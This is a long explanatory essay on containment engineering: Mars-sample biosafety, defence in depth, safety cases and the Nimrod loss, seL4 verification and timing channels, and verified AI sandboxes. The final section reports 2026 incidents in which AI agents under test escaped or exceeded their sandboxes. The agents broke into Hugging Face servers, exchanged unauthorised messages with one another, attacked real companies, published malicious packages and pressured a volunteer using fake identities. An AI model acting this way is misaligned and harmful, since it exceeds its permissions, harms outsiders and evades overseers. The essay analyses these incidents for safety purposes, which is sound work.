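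The one-in-a-million probability has a weaker basis. The group traced it to a 1973 notice in the U.S. Federal Register, which treated a risk that small as "essentially zero". The Food and Drug Administration adopted it for cancer risks from food, apparently without much expert consultation, and regulators elsewhere followed. Some apply it to lifetime risk and others to annual risk. NASA applied it to Mars samples in a 1999 letter, partly because the public and governments already accepted the figure. The group kept the figure, though it found a justification "almost impossible" to identify.

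The figure is also not the chance of a disaster:

*P(harm) = P(release) × P(harm | release)*

The one-in-a-million limit applies only to the chance that a particle is released. If a released particle had one chance in a thousand of causing harm, the total risk would be one in a billion, but nobody can estimate the chance of harm. The group thought it was low and described the limit as reducing an undetermined risk.

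Engineers can't demonstrate the limit by trial, because the rule of three would require about three million sample returns without a release. Sensors that can find a stray particle are not reliable enough, so the group expected the evidence to be indirect. For example, if a seal fails once in 1,000 times, and a leak detector misses a failed seal once in 1,000 times, the chance of an undetected leak is one in a million. This calculation again assumes that the two failures are independent. If a single impact could damage both the seal and the detector, the true chance would be much higher.

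The group judged that the most likely cause of a release would be human error or a deliberate act after the samples reached the laboratory, so hardware may not be the main problem. Human factors were outside the group's remit.

*2025 ESF MSR study* (Stoll, 2026) reports that a new European review kept both the one-in-a-million probability and the particle size. The review called the probability "a practical convention" and advised reconsidering it if a spacecraft found signs of life before the samples came back. The review considered living organisms in the samples very unlikely, because the rover that collected them cannot drill deep enough to reach material shielded from radiation, but the reviewers did not relax the requirements.

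The Mars samples may not come back soon. In January 2026 the U.S. Congress approved a budget that ended support for the existing Mars Sample Return programme but provided $110 million for future Mars missions, according to Universe Today's *NASA's Mars Sample Return Is Dead, Paving The Way For China*. Granted AI reports that China still plans to bring back samples by the early 2030s with its Tianwen-3 mission. Work on containment has continued. *Mars Sample Return Campaign* (Cowing, 2026), published in June, summarizes a proposed protocol for deciding when samples are safe to release. EarthSky describes another proposal, to quarantine samples on the Moon first. Distance would be a very different barrier from a sealed cabinet, but astronauts or equipment returning from the lunar laboratory would also need to be quarantined.

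### When another layer makes things worse

Critics of defence in depth argue that each new layer adds parts that can interact with the old ones. Fukushima provides two examples. Unit 1's isolation condenser could cool the reactor without pumps. But when the flood cut the control power, the condenser's leak-protection circuits responded as if a pipe had broken and signalled its valves to close, which helped to disable the cooling. Unit 4's building exploded even though its reactor contained no fuel at the time. The hydrogen had probably come from Unit 3, through shared vent pipes that were meant to protect the containments.

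Extra layers can also make people less careful. Before the Fukushima accident, the Japanese assumption that a severe accident was unthinkable rested partly on confidence in the plants' many protections. It is hard to measure how much carelessness a barrier causes. The three meltdowns at Fukushima are a reason to analyse each new layer together with the existing ones, and to keep testing each inner barrier as if it were the last, rather than a reason to have fewer barriers.

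Monitoring has a different weakness, which is that it prevents harm only if people detect a breach and respond before the damage becomes irreversible. Suppose a single organism escapes, its population doubles every day, and instruments can't detect it until there are a million. The alarm will sound after about 20 days. If organising a response takes another week, there will be more than 100 million organisms by the time it begins. A spilled poison does not multiply, so a late alarm may still leave time to clean it up.

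The European Science Foundation's group recommended preparing for a release anyway, with indicators chosen in advance, rapid warnings and response plans that local authorities could carry out. It wanted those plans to cover an undetected release, whose first sign might be a change in nearby plants, animals or people.

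## How is a safety case argued and challenged?

A designer who has given a barrier spare strength and independent backups still has to convince an authority that it is safe enough to use. In many industries, the designer or operator does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The argument has to explain why the evidence is enough, so test results alone are not a safety case.

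### From rules to arguments

A safety case requires the operator to find the hazards, say how it controls them, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under a checklist of rules, the authority instead decides in advance what makes a plant safe, and an inspector checks whether the operator has complied. A checklist is simple to enforce, but the people who write the rules learn mostly from past accidents, and a plant can satisfy every rule while containing a hazard that no rule mentions.

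*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The developer writes the case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and a decision-maker, such as a regulator or a board of directors, acts on it. A regulator may both review the case and act on it. Everyone is supposed to treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

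Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aircraft, describes what followed. A 1974 law replaced piecemeal workplace rules with general goals, and many dangerous industries began using safety cases to show that they met those goals. On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, wanted operators to use safety cases to show themselves, as well as the regulator, that their activities were safe. Britain made safety cases compulsory offshore in 1992.

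In civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each argue that their own part is safe. The Military Aviation Authority thinks this works because airliners fly in stable, well-understood conditions. It still leaves the connections between companies to be covered, and the 787 battery and the 737 engine cowl both failed there.

### A safety case for an air tank

Suppose a workshop wants approval to use a new steel tank for compressed air for ten years. The tank is a horizontal cylinder one metre across, with walls 8 millimetres thick, and it will hold air at up to 10 bar, about ten times atmospheric pressure. The owner's top claim is that the tank will not burst in normal use during those ten years. Three sub-claims support it.

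| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The new wall can carry 10 bar | A stress calculation, and a test in which the tank held water at 15 bar |
| The pressure will not exceed 10 bar | A bench test of the relief valve, which lets air out faster than the compressor can supply it |
| The wall will stay thick enough | Measurements on an identical tank in the same workshop, which lost 1 millimetre to rust in ten years |

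The owner also lists assumptions: the tank will hold only air, it will stay at room temperature, and nobody will cut or weld it.

The formula given earlier for a thin cylinder, *σ = pR/t*, puts the stress in the new wall at 62.5 megapascals. After ten years of rust, the wall would be 7 millimetres thick and the stress about 71 megapascals. The steel begins to stretch permanently at about 250 megapascals, so the tank appears to have plenty of margin.

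An assessor now looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. On the drawing she finds a shut-off valve between the tank and the relief valve, which lets a mechanic replace the relief valve without emptying the tank. If the mechanic forgets to reopen the shut-off valve, the pressure can climb past 10 bar. This defeater is a direct reason to think a claim is false. The owner answers it by removing the shut-off valve, which makes the tank safer and strengthens the argument.

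She next questions the rust measurements. The workshop took them on the side of the old tank, where the gauge was easy to use, but water condenses out of compressed air and collects at the bottom. The readings may therefore be accurate but still be poor evidence about the whole wall. The owner measures the bottom and finds that it lost 2 millimetres in ten years. A 6-millimetre wall would carry a stress of about 83 megapascals, a third of what the steel can take, so the sub-claim still holds, but with a smaller margin.

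She then points out that all three sub-claims could be true and the tank could still burst. The workshop will fill and empty it many times a day, and repeated loading can slowly grow a crack at a weld, even at a stress the steel could easily withstand once. This is a defeater for the inference from the sub-claims to the top claim. The owner agrees to have the welds checked for cracks every two years, but one weld lies under a support bracket where no instrument can reach it. The owner records this remaining doubt in the safety case. The authority can accept it, ask for a different bracket, or approve the tank for a shorter period.

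*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses "rebutting defeater" for a reason to believe the opposite of a claim, and "undercutting defeater" for a reason to doubt that the claim has been supported. It observes that safety engineers already question their own arguments but often leave the questions implicit. A later reviewer can check the answers only if someone wrote down the questions.

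### Eliminating doubts, and living with the rest

Eliminative argumentation builds confidence in a claim by eliminating these doubts. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed it at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, drawing on Francis Bacon's idea that evidence supports a claim by ruling out the ways it could be false. A hundred more water tests of the new tank would add little confidence, because they would reveal little about cracks after years of use. Inspecting the hidden weld once during those years would add much more.

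The method records how many of the identified defeaters the author has eliminated. The list of defeaters is more useful than this score. The tank's score of two out of three does not mean a 67 per cent chance that the tank is safe, and the owner could raise the score to nine out of ten by adding and resolving seven trivial doubts, without examining the weld.

Finding good defeaters takes imagination, and some researchers have tried using language models to help. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) proposes generating them with a model because existing methods do not cover every kind of weakness. A model might well suggest metal fatigue to someone who had forgotten it, but it could not tell from a drawing that a mechanic had since added a valve.

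In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose a stricter approach in which most steps of the argument are deductive, so that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. The tank's argument failed this test. To repair it, the owner would have to add a sub-claim that repeated filling will not crack the tank, which would turn the doubt about the inference into an ordinary claim that needs evidence. To make the step fully deductive, the owner would also have to claim that nothing else could burst the tank. As with the search methods described earlier, no analyst can prove that the list of possible causes is complete. The deductive form does not remove this problem, but it puts the assumption in one sentence that a reviewer can challenge.

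Bloomfield and Rushby also set a standard for belief called indefeasibility, which requires the author to be confident that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion. To avoid seeing only favourable evidence, the author deliberately searches for defeaters and may write a counter-case, which for the tank would be the best available argument that it will burst. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which applies their framework, repeats their view that no single measurement can express confidence in a case. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA gave a practical reason to agree when they found that proposed formulas for calculating such confidence could produce implausible results.

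Some doubts will remain, and Assurance 2.0 treats them as risks that somebody has to accept knowingly. The author records each doubt, judges how much harm it could do, and considers whether several small ones add up to a large one. The authority might reasonably accept the risk of a crack under the bracket if the crack would leak noisily for weeks before it became dangerous, but it should not if the tank could burst without warning. The framework does not determine which of these is true, and an author who wants approval has a motive to call a doubt small.

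### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft based on a 1940s airliner design, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after mid-air refuelling. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before.

The government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to find out what had gone wrong. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that fuel had reached a very hot air duct in a compartment beside one of the tanks. The fuel most probably overflowed through a valve during refuelling, ran back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped in again. If so, the valve and the duct may both have worked as designed. The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists what the safety case had said about this part of the aircraft:

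| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| The compartment had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
| Crews used the hot duct only to start the engines | They used it routinely in flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, operational aircraft had about one such leak a fortnight |

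The safety case missed the fuel route from the overflow valve, although crews had already seen fuel come out of the valve and re-enter the fuselage further back. It listed a fire at the duct as Hazard H73 but never properly assessed it.

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the Review's summary of how the safety case was prepared. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. It left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", with H73 in both groups, and did not disclose how many remained so when it handed over the work in 2004. The Ministry's project team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. The team later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ, a defence company hired as independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The people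 who flew and maintained the aircraft took no part, and few of them knew the safety case existed.

All three organisations assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. But many of the earlier flying hours had not tested the aircraft as it was in 2006, because BAE's predecessor had fitted the permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989 and the air force had been flying the fleet harder since the late 1990s.

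Cost cuts and reorganisation also contributed. The Review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes a logistics organisation under orders to cut its costs by 20 per cent in about five years. In 1998 an airworthiness team had warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do the same work with far fewer people. Officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

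Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and writing them in-house, with a major role for maintainers and operators. He wanted one concise document for each type of aircraft, kept up to date throughout its life, with a single register of risks. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", because an author asked to show that an aircraft is safe tends to look for reasons to say so. The government rejected the new name. It accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to a presentation by the Military Aviation Authority (2014), which was created as a result of the Review.

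### Was the method at fault?

Haddon-Cave (2017) defended safety cases in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, calling them "invaluable" if properly used but saying they could become a "comfort blanket". His Review had found that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. Tim Kelly of the University of York had warned in 2008 about several of the mistakes involved, such as treating the document as the goal and filing it away once it was approved.

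Critics, among them the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, reply that safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are so hard to write and review. They can point to Lord Cullen's investigation of a fatal train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. Witnesses told him that railway companies relied on consultants, wrote safety cases to satisfy the regulations, and had auditors who checked paperwork instead of actual practice. His reports appeared from 2001, while BAE was starting work on the Nimrod safety case.

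The Nimrod safety case broke the method's own rules so thoroughly that its failure tells us little about well-made cases, but it does show how easily a bad case can pass for a good one. If the same misuse appears in two industries, a regulator choosing the method has to expect it. However, the aircraft's flaws dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989, and the older system of rules had not caught them either. The safety case did add one danger. It wrongly stated that the compartment had fire suppression, which gave anyone who read it less reason to look further.

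### How much evidence is there that safety cases work?

There is little evidence on whether safety cases work, and most of it is opinion. Buhl and colleagues, citing a 2017 study for NASA by David Rinehart and colleagues, report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence that they are. Practitioners know the work well, but many of them make their living from it, which may bias their judgment.

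Accident records are hard to use to judge whether safety cases work, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose an industry had ten in the decade before it adopted safety cases and five in the decade after, with the same amount of activity. If the underlying risk had not changed, 15 accidents would still split at least that favourably by chance about 15 per cent of the time. Industries also tend to adopt safety cases after a disaster, when they are making many other changes. After Piper Alpha, Britain moved offshore safety to a different regulator and required emergency shut-off valves on pipelines, so a later fall in accidents could not be credited to safety cases alone.

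There is somewhat more evidence about whether readers can find faults in safety cases. In 2006 William Greenwell and colleagues published a list of common fallacies in safety arguments, based partly on errors they had found in real ones. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has reviewed many safety cases as a regulator. The Military Aviation Authority repeats some of the problems the Executive found in poor ones, including assertions in place of argument and unidentified major hazards. Neither the list nor the regulator's experience shows whether the same readers would have found more or fewer faults in an ordinary technical report.

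A fairly cheap experiment could test whether safety cases help reviewers find faults. Researchers could plant 20 errors in the documents for one system, give half the reviewers a safety case and the other half a conventional report with the same evidence, and count the errors each group found. Some of the errors should be false statements that reviewers could detect only by inspecting the equipment, like the one about the Nimrod's fire suppression. Even a clear result would show only that reviewers found more faults, which someone would still have to fix.

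### What makes a reviewer independent?

QinetiQ was a separate company titled independent adviser, but its approval provided no assurance because it had not read the work. A reviewer also needs the time and skill to find flaws, and enough standing to refuse to sign. Kelly noted that organisations usually recognise the skill of writing a safety case but often overlook the skill of criticising one.

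In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil industry, Haddon-Cave (2013) called for "thorough independence" in setting safety policy, regulating, auditing and enforcing. His own recommendation that the regulator own each aircraft's risk case does not fit this well, because a regulator that owns an argument is badly placed to judge it. The Military Aviation Authority's present manual instead makes the operator responsible for identifying and managing the risks, which leaves the regulator freer to object.

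An independent reviewer who reads only the safety case still depends on its author for the facts. The Nimrod case was internally consistent about fire suppression, so a careful reader could have approved that part. A reviewer who asked a mechanic at the Nimrods' base to show her the fire suppression equipment would have learned that there was none.

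## Can a software boundary be proved secure?

The Nimrod safety case failed partly because it described equipment that the aircraft did not have. A description of software can match the real system more closely, because a program's text largely determines what it does, and engineers can prove mathematical statements about that text. For a few small systems, they have proved that one piece of software keeps other programs apart whatever those programs do. Such a proof still relies on a description of the processor, and in 2018 researchers showed that the usual description left out something important.

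### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it can't pass information to anyone except the person using it. Suppose a customer gives her accounts to a tax program written by a stranger. The program has to read the accounts, but it must not send them to the stranger. She could discover a calculation error from the program's answer, but she would probably never know if it leaked her accounts.

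The program could save the accounts in a file that the program's owner can read. It could hide some information in the bill, which the owner has to see. It could also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program can detect the changes in speed. Lampson called these storage channels, legitimate channels and covert channels.

Covert channels exist because programs on one computer share memory, disks and processor time. Similarly, two neighbours who share a hot-water tank can each tell when the other has had a bath, although nobody designed the tank to carry messages.

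Forbidding a program to call any other program would confine it, but Lampson thought this impractical because even an ordinary request to the operating system can leak information. The operating system therefore has to find and block every channel. Lampson believed that the number of channels was finite but that there was "not likely to be any rigorous way" of identifying them all. He listed the six examples he could think of.

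He suggested limiting how fast a covert channel could carry information, a less demanding alternative for customers who could tolerate some leakage. Whether this is enough depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key would leak in just over four minutes, while a one-terabyte file holding an AI model would take about 250,000 years.

### What the seL4 proof establishes

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the memory and processor for every other program. A flaw in it can undo all the separation between those programs. seL4 is a small kernel with about 10,000 lines of verified code, while Linux has tens of millions. Researchers in Australia completed the main proof about seL4 in 2009.

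The seL4 proof starts from a specification, which states in formal logic how the kernel should respond to each request. It shows that the kernel's C code can do only what the specification allows. The original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler was correct. On some processors, a later proof also covers the machine instructions that the compiler produces from the C code.

The researchers also proved that the specification enforces isolation. If someone has set up the system properly, one program can't change another's data, block its access to resources, or learn its information without permission. The third property, confidentiality, has a precise definition. Let *s₁* and *s₂* be two starting states of the computer that differ only in a secret held by one program, and let *low(s)* be everything a second program can observe in state *s*. Then

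*if low(s₁) = low(s₂), then low(run(s₁)) = low(run(s₂))*

The second program sees the same thing whatever the secret is, so it can't learn the secret.

Linking this property to the code is difficult because code can satisfy its specification and still leak a secret. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a random-number function whose specification allows it to return any integer. A version that always returned a secret password would satisfy that specification. The seL4 researchers avoided this problem by making the specification determine all behaviour that another program could observe.

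The proof-checking program Isabelle verifies the steps from the security properties down to the C code. The proofs now total well over a million lines, about a hundred for each line of verified kernel code.

The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years nobody has found a defect in the verified code of the kind the proofs exclude. People have found small defects in every class of code the proofs leave out. The project is judging its own work, but CompCert, a compiler with a comparable proof, provides similar evidence. Independent testers spent about six processor-years trying to make it produce wrong code, and found none of the middle-stage errors they had found in every other compiler they tested.

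### The listed assumptions

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out where a fault could still occur. The main assumptions are these:

| Assumption | Example of how it could fail |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of low-level code (on Arm processors) are correct | The kernel mishandles a switch between programs |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | The kernel starts in a state the proof does not cover |
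| The hardware behaves as the model predicts | A cosmic ray changes a value in memory |
| Devices with direct access to memory are absent or well behaved | A network card overwrites the kernel |
| The model includes every channel for information | A program learns a secret by timing its own work |

The project says of the last assumption, "We know this not to be the case". The confidentiality proof therefore covers only the channels in the model, which do not include timing.

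Users can also lose the protection by setting up the system badly. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns that seL4's proofs cover only certain configurations, so a downloaded kernel may not be a verified one. The multicore version, for instance, remains unverified. Even on a verified kernel, a developer who gives two programs write access to each other's memory removes the isolation between them.

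There is another gap between the specification and what people expect of it. Sison (2026) points out in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that nobody has yet proved that the specification matches the English descriptions in seL4's manual. A programmer who relies on the manual may therefore depend on behaviour that the proof does not guarantee.

### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018 researchers disclosed two sets of processor flaws, Spectre and Meltdown. Both came from the way modern processors save time by guessing which instructions they will need next and carrying them out early. If a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the early work can still change what is in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. This affects how quickly later instructions run.

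With Meltdown, which mainly affected Intel processors, this early work could include reading memory that the program had no permission to read. The processor discarded the value, but the timing of later work could reveal it. With Spectre, an attacker could make another program do early work that exposed that program's secrets. Buckley and colleagues note that the code that leaked the secrets could be entirely innocent.

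A kernel proof has the form "if the processor behaves like model *M*, then secrets do not leak". Real processors produce the results their manuals specify, but the manuals do not specify how long each step takes or what it leaves in the cache. *M* omits these effects too, so the proof is mathematically valid but cannot show that secrets are safe on a real machine.

Timing leaks were a known failure mode that the seL4 proof did not cover. Lampson had described leaks through a computer's speed 45 years earlier, and the seL4 researchers had openly excluded timing. But almost everyone who had approved a system before 2017 probably did not know that a processor's guesses could be used to make harmless code leak. Someone reading the proof's assumptions could have seen that timing was a weak point without realising how serious the weakness was.

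### Closing the timing channels

Makers of operating systems and processors responded to the 2018 flaws with specific fixes. *Time Protection* (2018) proposed a more general defence, in which the kernel stops programs from affecting one another's speed, as it already stops them from reading one another's memory.

The kernel gives each program its own section of the larger caches. The smaller caches and other records of recent activity inside a processor core are too small to divide, so the kernel clears them whenever it switches programs. Clearing may take longer after some activities than others, which would reveal something about the previous program. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed time before starting the next program. For example, if clearing can take up to 50 microseconds, the next program always starts after 50 microseconds.

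The Intel-type and Arm processors the researchers tested had no instruction to clear some of these records, so the kernel could not close every channel. Researchers at ETH Zürich have since helped build a prototype, based on the open RISC-V design, that can clear the records, wait for the required time, and divide its largest cache flexibly. According to Sison, the prototype now has all the hardware features that were missing.

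Proving that the defence works is also difficult, because manufacturers don't publish exactly how their caches behave. Buckley and colleagues avoid needing these details by identifying every memory address a program might touch and showing that no pattern of access within that set can affect another program's timing, provided the hardware meets stated requirements. Their method assumes a single processor core and programs that have no permission to communicate.

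The proof for seL4 itself is still unfinished. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) reported in September that adding a changing record of touched addresses to the specification had left more than 685 existing proofs broken, even after the team had repaired others. The team now uses a fixed set of addresses, which disturbs much less of the earlier work.

Allowing programs to communicate creates further difficulties. Suppose one program may send data to another but must receive nothing back. If they share memory, the receiver can affect the sender's speed just by reading the data. The kernel can prevent this by copying the data into separate memory, but in tests on seL4 the copying added roughly 19 to 34 per cent overhead per block of memory.

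### The theorem about harmful programs

A broader doubt about containment comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016; journal version 2021) used this result in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* to argue that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm people.

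Their proof starts by supposing that such a procedure exists and always gives the right answer. Take any program *T* and input *I*, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run *T* on *I*, without any contact with the outside world.
2. Do something harmful.

The new program reaches the second step only if *T* stops, so it is harmful exactly when *T* stops. The procedure could then solve the halting problem by checking whether the new program is harmful. Turing proved that no procedure can solve the halting problem, so the supposed procedure can't exist.

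The proof is sound, but it applies only to a procedure that must classify every program correctly. It doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is harmless. For example, a program that adds two numbers and stops is easy to analyse. A checker can also reject every program it can't prove harmless. It will reject some harmless programs, but it doesn't have to let any harmful ones through.

A barrier often works without anyone having to predict what a program will do. For example, a timer that cuts a computer's power after an hour will stop every program on it, even though no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program would stop on its own. The seL4 proof similarly establishes limits on how the kernel responds to requests, so it covers every program that runs on the kernel, including ones whose behaviour nobody can predict.

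Alfonseca and colleagues consider formal verification useless for containing a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. They argue that verification works only for highly restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence could run any program and would take in information about the whole world. This is a good objection to verifying the AI, but a weak one to verifying the barrier around it, because the barrier is much simpler.

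A stronger argument is that complete isolation would prevent people from benefiting from the AI, so its owners will want to get answers from it. If an answer is itself a program, or advice that someone will follow, deciding whether it is safe can be as hard as the original problem. A verified barrier can ensure that information leaves only by the approved route, but users still have to judge what comes out.

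### Verified isolation in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent project was designed for cloud computing, not specifically for AI. Cloud companies use software called a hypervisor to divide one physical computer into several virtual machines, often for different customers. Mulligan (2025) announced in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that Amazon Web Services (AWS) had verified a small component that controls access to each virtual machine's memory. The models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines and have since grown to about 330,000 (Becker, Chong and colleagues, 2026).

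The AWS engineers proved that the component follows its specification and that one virtual machine can't read or change another's private data, except for information the rules allow out. The proofs concern one component of the hypervisor and cover the main operations for starting, running and stopping a virtual machine, so Saidi overstates the result in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* by calling it the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. Becker and colleagues list managing attached devices among the work still to come. The proofs also assume that the compiler and the hardware are correct. AWS says it plans to let outsiders inspect the code and proofs, which would make its claims easier to check.

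A developer could run an AI agent in one of these virtual machines. The proof would help protect other customers on the same computer, but it would not show whether the developer had given the agent too much access to the internet.

Work aimed directly at AI sandboxes has proved less. *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (2026) uses an automatic solver to look for arithmetic errors in sandbox software, such as a number that grows too large for the space reserved for it. The method is designed to report only errors that can occur in its model of the software, even if it misses others. A clean result is therefore much weaker than seL4's proof.

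*Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, found that most sandboxing defences still emphasised practical isolation over formal guarantees. One exception was a design for physical equipment that encloses an unverified AI controller and guarantees safety whatever the AI does. Such a guarantee is easiest when engineers can define safety simply. For example, a small verified component could block any command that would overfill a tank. Such a rule is much harder to write for an agent that writes software or answers email.

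Other designs rely on tests. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a sandbox that can reverse an agent's actions and intercepted every high-risk command in its developers' own evaluation. That result supports only a statistical limit on how often the sandbox would miss similar commands.

### Which unknown failures a proof removes

A proof can rule out failure modes that nobody has thought of, which neither a list nor a test can do. If its assumptions hold, the seL4 proof covers every sequence of requests an agent could send, including a sequence of a thousand that no tester has tried. It therefore remains useful against an adversary that searches for a request that would breach the barrier.

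The proof rules out only failures that would appear in the model and break the stated property. It can't rule out a leak through a part of the processor that the model omits, and a mistake in the specification would carry over into correctly verified code. It also leaves every permitted route open. If a developer allows an agent to send messages to an outside server, the agent can put a stolen password in a message without the kernel violating its specification.

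A typical AI sandbox is also hard to verify because of its size. It may include a full operating system, network software and tools that its developers update every week, and each change to verified code may require new proofs. Developers can reduce the work by verifying only a small kernel or hypervisor underneath and treating everything above it as untrusted. This protects whatever is outside the virtual machine, but only if the developers also control the virtual machine's network connections.

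Engineers can also use the list of assumptions to decide where to test. seL4's developers run many tests on the hardware interfaces that their proof assumes work correctly. A sandbox developer could do the same with network permissions and start-up settings, where a mistake would allow the agent to escape even though the proof was still valid.

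## Which assumptions failed in AI test environments in 2026?

In 2026, AI agents under test reached outsiders' computers because developers and testers had relied on assumptions that proved false. Their published accounts are useful in the way aircraft accident reports are, although in most cases the organisation that made the mistake also wrote the report.

### A shared service assumed to be sound

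In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The tests ran in a sandbox with no direct internet connection. The agents needed to install software, so they could use one internal service that fetched packages from outside. OpenAI (2026) described the environment as "highly isolated", but the isolation depended on that service, which was another company's product and had a serious flaw that nobody had discovered.

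The agents found the flaw and used the service to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords and some private data. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

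There had been precursors. Agents left the first unauthorised messages on 12 May, and in late May a team at OpenAI noticed some of the messages and some forbidden internet access. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary posted on the LessWrong forum, stresses that the team neither halted the work nor told its superiors. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the package service, and it stopped working. The security team fixed one known weakness and rebuilt the service, but OpenAI acknowledges that the people in charge of the repair did not know about the messages. The company restarted the tests with the same service as the only way out of the test environment, and agents had internet access again by 8 July.

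Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. Security monitoring at OpenAI raised an alarm about the company's own systems on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day. It then locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some training, and began building more isolated sandboxes with less internet access. In its technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

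### An internet connection that nobody had checked

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own test records. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The testing company Irregular had built exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden text. Anthropic believed the exercises ran offline, but they were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither had checked.

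In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real one, and Claude attacked the real company, obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it about an hour later. In the third, Claude scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. The earliest incident was in April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed the incidents.

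Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. It has since introduced closer monitoring and set requirements that outside testers must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also attacked a real website during an exercise run by Irregular that should have been offline. Irregular had told OpenAI about related incidents involving other developers in the same testing environment. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* lists Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers whose models have caused breaches in recent months. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, at least, were a common-cause failure, because both developers depended on one tester's network settings.

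### A permission drawn too widely

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately connected its agents to the internet. The agents needed to download tools, and AISI wanted to see what they could do under the same conditions as a human attacker. It had also switched off the filters that developers normally use to block cyberattacks.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

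The agents' actions reached people and organisations outside the test. AISI says this was not a sandbox escape, because it had opened the connection itself and no agent broke into its other systems. That is accurate in the same way that an engine failure can be called "contained" when the fan case holds but pieces of the cowl hit the cabin. The agents needed permission to fetch tools, and the same permission let them open accounts, send messages and submit code.

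The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour. It is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test. Staff must also justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.

### Why six in 141,006 is not a failure rate

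Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found that six of them, or about one in 23,500, had led to unauthorised access.

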